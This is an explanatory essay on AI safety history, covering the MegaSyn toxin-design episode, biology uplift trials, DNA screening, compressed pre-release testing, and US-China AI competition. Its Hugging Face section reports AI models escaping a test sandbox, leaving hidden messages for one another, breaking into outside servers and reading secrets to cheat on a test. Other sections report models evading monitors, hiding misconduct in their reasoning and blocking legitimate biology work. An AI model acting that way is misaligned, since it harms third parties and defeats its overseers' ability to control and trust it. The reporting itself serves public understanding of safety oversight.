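The most valuable years that Hinton and Bengio missed were probably 2019 to 2023, when researchers could already run relevant experiments on language models. In September 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on people's ratings of its answers. During one run, a programming error reversed the scores while the researchers slept, and the model learned to write the obscene text that people had rated lowest. Wiener had predicted this sort of failure 59 years earlier, but researchers could only now observe it in a language model and look for a remedy.

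Hinton's forecast of December 2024 implies that superintelligence will arrive between 2029 and 2044. If so, a researcher who started safety work in 2023 has 6 to 21 years for it, and one who started in 2019 has 10 to 25. The four extra years add two thirds to the time if superintelligence comes early, but only about a fifth if it comes late. Safety work done in those years could also have brought superintelligence closer. OpenAI later used the same training on people's ratings to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success drew far more money into the race.

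## The drug-discovery program that proposed nerve agents, 2021–2022

OpenAI worried about misuse before it published GPT-2, but Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, had used AI to look for medicines since 2015 without considering misuse. It first considered the problem in 2021, and only because the organizers of a Swiss arms control conference asked how people might use such software to cause harm, a question the company's staff answered in less than a day.

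### One night's work

A Swiss government laboratory holds the conference every two years to identify advances in chemistry and biology that might threaten security. In Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, recalled that he accepted the invitation partly because the location looked good in pictures. He was running out of time to prepare when he thought of using the company's program, MegaSyn, to search for poisons instead of medicines.

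MegaSyn proposes molecules and predicts what they will do in the body. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, left it running one evening. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Many were new, and some of these were predicted to be more toxic than any known agent. Ekins had expected only a few molecules that resembled existing weapons.

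According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They did not narrow the list or make any of the molecules. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had shown the threat was real.

### Why the staff had not thought of it

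In a commentary published in March 2022, Ekins, Urbina and their co-authors wrote that they had never thought about misuse. They were vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but assumed these did not apply to them because they worked on computers. Even their projects on Ebola and nerve toxins had not made them think of it. They had always tried to avoid toxicity in their molecules, and they had not been trained to consider misuse.

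Chris von Csefalvay, a computational scientist, found nothing new in the result. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), he wrote that just about anyone who has designed drugs by computer knows that the methods can be used for harm. This is compatible with the staff's account, since they knew enough to work out whether theirs could be, but nobody had asked. Szilard's colleagues in 1935 had a better reason to ignore him, because nobody had yet found a reaction that would work.

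Security specialists had asked similar questions. Hendrix noted in Tech Policy Press that Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the commentary, had warned in December 2020 that new technology might make novel biological weapons possible. Ekins and Urbina had little contact with people who studied weapons, whereas the organizers of Asilomar had known about weapons and kept them off the agenda.

Sam Weiss Evans, who studies the governance of security risks in science, blamed the way governments and universities organize research. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argued that American oversight concentrated on lists of known pathogens and left few resources for anything else, and that most researchers had no incentive to discuss security. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) similarly describes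 safeguards aimed mainly at laboratories that handle biological materials. The US government has since rescinded its main policy on such research, issued in May 2024.

Evans wanted scientists to consider security from the start and to treat all research as dual-use. Reviewing every project in depth would be wasteful, since participants in the National Academies workshop thought most computational biology was probably of little concern. It would take less work to ask every team the question the Swiss organizers asked, and to review only the projects with worrying answers. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, published in June 2026, proposes weighing the risks and benefits of biological AI models before anyone builds them. Reviewers often have to guess what a model will be able to do, but MegaSyn's abilities would have been easy to predict.

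### What they published and what they kept back

Urbina worried that by speaking out "we could inspire instead of prevent." He and Ekins decided to describe the danger publicly but withhold the molecules. In March 2022 they briefed White House science and security officials by video. The officials asked for the data, and Ekins refused. He also refused requests from other scientists. Urbina kept the list of molecules encrypted on a computer with no internet connection.

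The refusal probably made little difference to what the US government could do, because its own chemists could have repeated the work. But each additional copy of the list would have increased the risk of a leak, and officials didn't need one to understand the problem.

The commentary recommended offering sensitive models through an online service, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. It also suggested a code of conduct, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and ethics training for science and computing students. The company planned to restrict access to its own software. Ekins told Scientific American that an online service could limit how many molecules each user generated and steer users away from toxic ones.

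These controls would mainly hinder people who can't build a similar program themselves. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, published in July 2026, also considers withholding sensitive data, but warns that governments might recreate both the data and the models. Individuals and small groups would find this harder, and would also find it harder to make a chemical weapon from a design. Critics of the commentary focused on this second difficulty.

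### How much the list proved

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, told Radiolab that she found the commentary "a little bit too alarmist." She compared the molecules to elaborate cakes for which the company had only a list of ingredients. Past weapons programs had often failed to make things that seemed possible in theory, and she thought new regulation could be premature until somebody showed that AI made weapons easier to produce. Chris Bassil, a medical researcher, pointed out in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* that AI had not produced miracle drugs either, partly because so much difficult work comes after the design.

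Von Csefalvay doubted that anyone needed new nerve agents, because existing ones were lethal enough. He expected nearly all of the 40,000 molecules to be useless in practice. He also feared that frightening headlines would lead to rules that hampered honest researchers without stopping a determined government.

The commentary had conceded part of this, saying that the company had not assessed whether anyone could make the molecules. In response to the broader criticism, Ekins said that he did not want to portray the software as bad, because it had a lot of value, but that people should consider its "dark side." He and Urbina saw their work as a first step in drawing attention to misuse. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

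*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review of cancer drug design, gives the fairest assessment: the company showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design program, but not that the new molecules were toxic. So 40,000 is a poor measure of the danger. If, for example, 1 percent of the molecules were as toxic as predicted and chemists could make 1 percent of those, four would remain. Even four might matter, but a government able to make them could already make the known agents.

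The publicity may have spread the idea. Ekins admitted that it was "bad enough" to have published the article. If von Csefalvay is right about what specialists already knew, most of them learned nothing new from the article, and few other readers of the headlines could have made a nerve agent. The people most likely to get the idea from it were skilled chemists who, like Ekins and Urbina before 2021, had never considered misuse. But the warning was meant for these same chemists, so any attempt to warn them carried some risk.

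### Testing whether AI helps novices

By 2025 chatbots were outperforming experts on many written biology tests, and the question Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had raised about chemistry applied to biology too. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the chatbots' knowledge helped people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that ran without their usual safety filters.

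The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on separate tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, and they received no instructions beyond safety training. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The main measure was whether a volunteer completed all three core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
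|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks, as forecast | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, but a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

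So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, nine or ten of the 77 people in the AI group would have been expected to finish instead of about five. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting such an effect. They had also simplified some tasks and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder. However, later models or users with more practice might do better.

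In tests done entirely on computers, by contrast, Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two results fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's distinction between designing something and making it. They are less reassuring about trained biologists, who already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked.

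*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the laboratory trial's result and saw one another's predictions. But such trials are slow. Companies launched four new frontier models while this one was running, according to one of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He suggested running large trials about twice a year and estimated that this one had cost $1.9 million.

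### Screening DNA orders

Making a designed virus or protein usually requires custom DNA, which most laboratories buy. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience discussed how companies can control access at this stage, when a computer design becomes physical. Many manufacturers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

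AI can make screening for dangerous proteins less reliable by designing proteins that may work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that they had used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins. Screening programs missed many of them. After software updates, the programs caught about 97 percent of the variants judged most likely to work.

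The Microsoft team made none of the proteins and published only after the software updates were available. An independent biosecurity organization controls access to the sensitive details. Ekins and Urbina had no remedy comparable to those updates.

Screening works only if manufacturers do it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still pointed to gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research that September. DNA screening also can't stop anyone from making a chemical weapon, so it would not have helped with MegaSyn's list.

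### The thresholds that AI companies apply

Several AI companies now specify in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026 the company judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly distinguishes between helping novices make known weapons and helping experts develop new ones.

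The second threshold is hard to test. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's public evidence, found that the company's assessment rested mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model fell short in strategic judgment and expert-level ideas. These exercises take a lot of work, and their results depend partly on how well the testers use the model.

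Companies also write their own thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's earlier definition of CB-2 covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The 2026 version covers only models that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold appears harder to meet, because a model could help a team greatly without replacing its best experts.

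The safeguards also affect honest users. In August 2026 Anthropic changed its public model to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In November its newest public model still blocked most biology research tasks, and life scientists could apply for access to a less restricted version (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). A company like Ekins's, which predicts toxicity to make safer drugs, might well have to apply.

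The questions such a company asks are often indistinguishable from those of a dangerous one. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. In one, a user affiliated with a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Leong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the user tried to get around the safeguards after Claude refused. Despite that headline, Anthropic stressed that intent was hard to judge, because people developing vaccines often use the same methods.

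The trial researcher writing for METR thought companies should build safeguards before a trial proves they are needed, because good filters take months to develop and they improve with use. Anthropic had done this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. Hong and colleagues began their trial the next month with models including Opus 4, and found at most a modest benefit. Opus 4 may not have needed these protections yet, but they gave Anthropic 16 months of practice before it released Mythos 5.1.

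## Competition between AI companies and the time given to safety testing, 2022–2026

AI companies test each new model for dangers shortly before release, so the testing has to fit into a launch schedule. Formal models of AI races predict that competition will shorten the time for testing. The published dates only partly support this. OpenAI reportedly spent about six months testing GPT-4, while outside testers since 2024 have usually had between a few days and three weeks with a new model. But companies now also do safety work that hardly existed in 2022.

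### The replies to ChatGPT

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months testing and adjusting it. According to a February 2023 report in *The New York Times*, its leaders worried in mid-November that a rival might release a chatbot first, so they told staff to prepare one quickly from an older model. ChatGPT came out 13 days later. Anthropic had trained its own chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, partly because it feared starting a race.

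Google had also built chatbots but kept them from the public. In December 2022 its managers declared a "code red." The next month *The New York Times* described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and create a "green lane" for faster ethics reviews. This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's product led a company to shorten its safety checks.

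Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, with an advertisement that contained a factual error about a space telescope. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each because the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love to a journalist.

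Microsoft revealed in March that the Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4. Some of the public had therefore been using a version of GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI released the model and published its test results. Microsoft later confirmed that it had also tried an early version in India without first consulting the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

### How long testers had

The next accusations of haste concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. A *Washington Post* investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, reported that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to speed through a new test for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. They completed the test in one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, and one person said, "We basically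 failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A company spokesperson acknowledged to the *Post* that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). They said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester of the new models called the shorter period "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

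Developers publish some testing periods in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists these figures and others from outside testers. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The table combines this list with the press reports.

| Model | Released | Who tested it | Length |
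|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI staff and outside experts | About 6 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI staff, for catastrophic risks | 1 week |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | About 10 weeks before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
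| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Britain's AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Britain's AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Britain's AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, for biological risks | 8 days |

Comparing six months with a few days is misleading because the figures cover different kinds of testing. GPT-4's six months covered everything OpenAI did to test and correct the model, and nobody has published how long each outside expert had it. The two GPT-4o figures differ tenfold because one covers a single set of internal tests, while the other covers a long period in which outsiders tried several unfinished versions. For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for METR's work, while METR reported three weeks.

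Comparisons of testing time are more reliable when the tester and the company stay the same. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks for a smaller release that November. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week to three working days. These figures show no steady decline after 2024, and the long-term decline depends heavily on including GPT-4.

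Testers have little time by the standard that regulators recommend. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most tests of severe risks. METR had three weeks, or 15 business days, with GPT-5, and the British institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also had a short period with Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

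### What outside testers can see

A long testing period is of limited use if testers can't examine much. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared companies' outside testing. xAI reported the longest access, at more than five weeks, but did not name its testers. OpenAI's longest was between two and three weeks, but it named nine groups that had tested GPT-5, including American and British government institutes. OpenAI also let testers use versions without the usual safeguards, which helps them learn what the model can do.

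Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to test models. They often had to share one connection to the model, with usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that outside evaluators' access has improved but is still limited. METR (2026) received the model's full written reasoning and information about incidents inside OpenAI. But METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report, and OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR said it had not changed any conclusions at OpenAI's request, though it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

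*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found in January that outside testers rarely got access to a model more than a few weeks before its launch. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside testers still could not examine companies' live internal systems that September. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules. The law may make testers less dependent on companies' goodwill, but annual audits are too infrequent to replace testing each new model.

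### What companies say they will do about rivals

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out danger thresholds and the precautions for each. A framework could protect safety work from competition if a company promised to follow it whatever its rivals did. Several companies have instead reserved the right to adjust theirs in response to what rivals do.

In the framework it adopted in April 2025, OpenAI said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

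Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that adopting its own precautions "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without adequate protection, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

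The reasoning is sound for one company at a time, because a second company's safeguards prevent less harm if anyone can already download a dangerous model. But several companies can each be right that they add little risk and still add a lot together. Suppose the first unprotected model creates a 10 percent chance of disaster and each additional one adds 2 percentage points. If five more companies drop their safeguards, the chance doubles. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is therefore more important than its promise to stay more careful than its rival, which by itself would allow safeguards only slightly better than the worst.

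In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its earlier unilateral commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it wanted every developer to take. Anthropic would also publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the revised policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He argued that if keeping AI safe requires the industry-wide steps, a leading company that does less is not doing enough. The best reply is that a pause by Anthropic might have achieved little, because in models such as Gan's, rivals slow down only partly. But such models leave out the employees and officials who had relied on the old commitment when making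 their own decisions.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the change among reasons to doubt Anthropic. Mowshowitz reproduced the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules about how it uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos.

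Companies can also weaken a safety framework by leaving out a testing schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of zero for how often it tests, because the company had written only that it typically repeats evaluations when a model "nears or completes training." A developer in a hurry could test once at the end of training and still comply.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

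On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models did this to cheat on a test of how well they could find and exploit software flaws. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, so a longer wait before a public launch would not have prevented the break-in.

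OpenAI had isolated the test environment from the internet, except for a service that let the models install software. Copies of the research model found flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They then searched outside companies' systems for answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the copies ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code. They also read 956 passwords and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

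OpenAI had more than six weeks of warning. In late May, one of its teams noticed that a model was using the message board and that models had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert drew attention to the message board again, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. In early July, the security team repaired part of the system without realizing what the messages meant, and testing resumed. Within days, the models rebuilt the message board and reached the internet again.

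OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concluded that the company had not applied its strongest safeguards to internal tests. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company calculated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In later trials, the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in its public products made such attacks over 100 times less common.

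The test made misconduct more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed on the message board. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for cheating. Much of the effort did not even help the models cheat, because most of them already had the answers. They continued because they had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

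The incident strongly suggests that OpenAI's precautions had fallen behind its models' abilities, but it is only weak evidence that competition was the reason. OpenAI blamed gaps in its safeguards and poor communication between teams. Competitive pressure may have contributed, because monitoring more tests takes computing power that a company could use for research. However, OpenAI did not say it had left the monitoring off to save time or money.

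OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot." It paused one type of training for models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring for its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

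Other companies soon found similar incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed this mistake rather than the models' aims, but it later walked back the letter. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

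Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, concluded that outsiders should test models during training, since a model can do harm long before its release. OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI's staff were widely using the model. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to pass tests of its behavior before staff could use it at all.

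### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports let outsiders check its reasoning as well as its models. In February 2026 the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

In October METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's next report on misalignment, the danger that models would act against the company's wishes. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that Anthropic's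 methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If METR is right, the main protection will weaken as the models improve. In November, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explains that the report was heavily redacted because a detailed account of what caused the speedup might help others go faster.

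### What companies do more of than in 2022

The strongest evidence against a simple decline is how much safety work companies have added. When OpenAI was testing GPT-4, neither the British nor the American government had an institute for testing AI models. By 2024, according to OpenAI, more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called its evaluation of GPT-5 a big step forward. METR measured what the model could do and also checked its written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

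Software also does some testing faster than people can, which OpenAI gave the *Financial Times* as a reason for its shorter testing periods. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used AI attackers to look for ways around the safeguards and replayed more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of hidden malicious instructions in an automated test, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, a roughly 18-fold drop in the failure rate.

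Automated tests are less useful for dangers that nobody has thought of. A GPT-4 tester told the *Financial Times* that testers discovered some of the model's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. This makes it harder to interpret a good score from such a model on an automated test.

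Companies have also delayed or restricted some models. After Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, OpenAI delayed Astra to strengthen its security. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve some of their models' hacking abilities for approved users. These decisions cost the companies sales but protect them from blame for an attack.

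Safety also has some commercial value. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned." In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the model's predecessor went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But this commercial incentive is weak for dangers that customers can't see, and investors expect companies to keep improving their models. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of trillions of dollars.

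Hiring more safety staff does not help much if managers ignore them. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in October 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his view that AI companies are not "being nearly careful enough." People who resign in protest are not a representative sample, but Leike and Robinson had direct knowledge of the work.

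### Less safety work, or less for what the models can do

AI companies probably do much more safety work than in 2022, but the evidence shows that they give some tests too little time and that competition is sometimes a reason. Google's faster ethics reviews are the clearest case, because the company planned them in response to ChatGPT. The evidence against OpenAI over GPT-4o is also fairly strong, since several people independently described a fixed launch date. In a July 2026 statement, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

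There is a stronger case that testing time fell relative to the models' abilities. METR measures a model by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. The figure was about an hour and a half for o3 in April 2025. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR changed its tasks in between and did not consider any of the newer figures reliable. But even the 11-hour figure, about seven times that of o3, suggests a far more capable model, and testers did not have seven times as long to examine it.

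Frequent releases make the problem worse. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days later, on November 17. If OpenAI had tested Astra for six months after training, as it did GPT-4, GPT-6.2 could have been ready before testers finished. A small update may not need six months of testing, and testers can reuse much of their earlier work. But if models improve twice as fast and companies release them equally often, each release contains twice as much new ability to examine. Testers then need twice as much time, or methods twice as fast, to keep up.

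## The United States, China and military AI

AI companies race mainly against one another, but they often point to China when they argue against strict regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030." If the two countries are racing, safety work may have even less time than it would under competition between companies alone, because no authority can impose a common rule on both countries.

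People use "AI race" for at least three competitions: to build the strongest models, to put AI to military use, and to secure chips and energy. The US and Chinese governments' statements and actions vary from one competition to the next.

### What each government has declared and done

President Donald Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins!" in a September 2026 post quoted in NDTV Profit's *'More Of A Hoax Than Climate Change'*. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi said at the White House that AI development should stay "always under human control" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

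The same summit produced a dialogue on AI's risks and a plan for a channel to report incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to call AI "super intelligence," so in official statements the term no longer refers only to AI smarter than people. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump then spoke of "joint guardrails," but opposed any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value," according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). None of the reported agreements limits how fast either country develops AI.

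Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

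The American and Chinese militaries both want more AI. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. The Shenzhen understanding allows both plans, since an officer can approve a machine's recommendation in seconds.

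The competition over chips and energy has produced the most rules. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy is the H200, which is in the company's second tier and requires a license. On November 16 the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, where they had been renting computing power. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind (The Straits Times). Trump said in July that the AI industry would need twice the electricity the country now has, and that he was letting companies build their own power plants (Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026)).

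On October 16, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology that is already public and does not cover foreigners who use Chinese models online. The controls would therefore limit the spread of Chinese know-how more than the spread of Chinese AI.

### How AI could speed up an arms race

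AI could speed up the development of every kind of weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation." They worry most about inventions that would undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. For example, AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or improve missile defense enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

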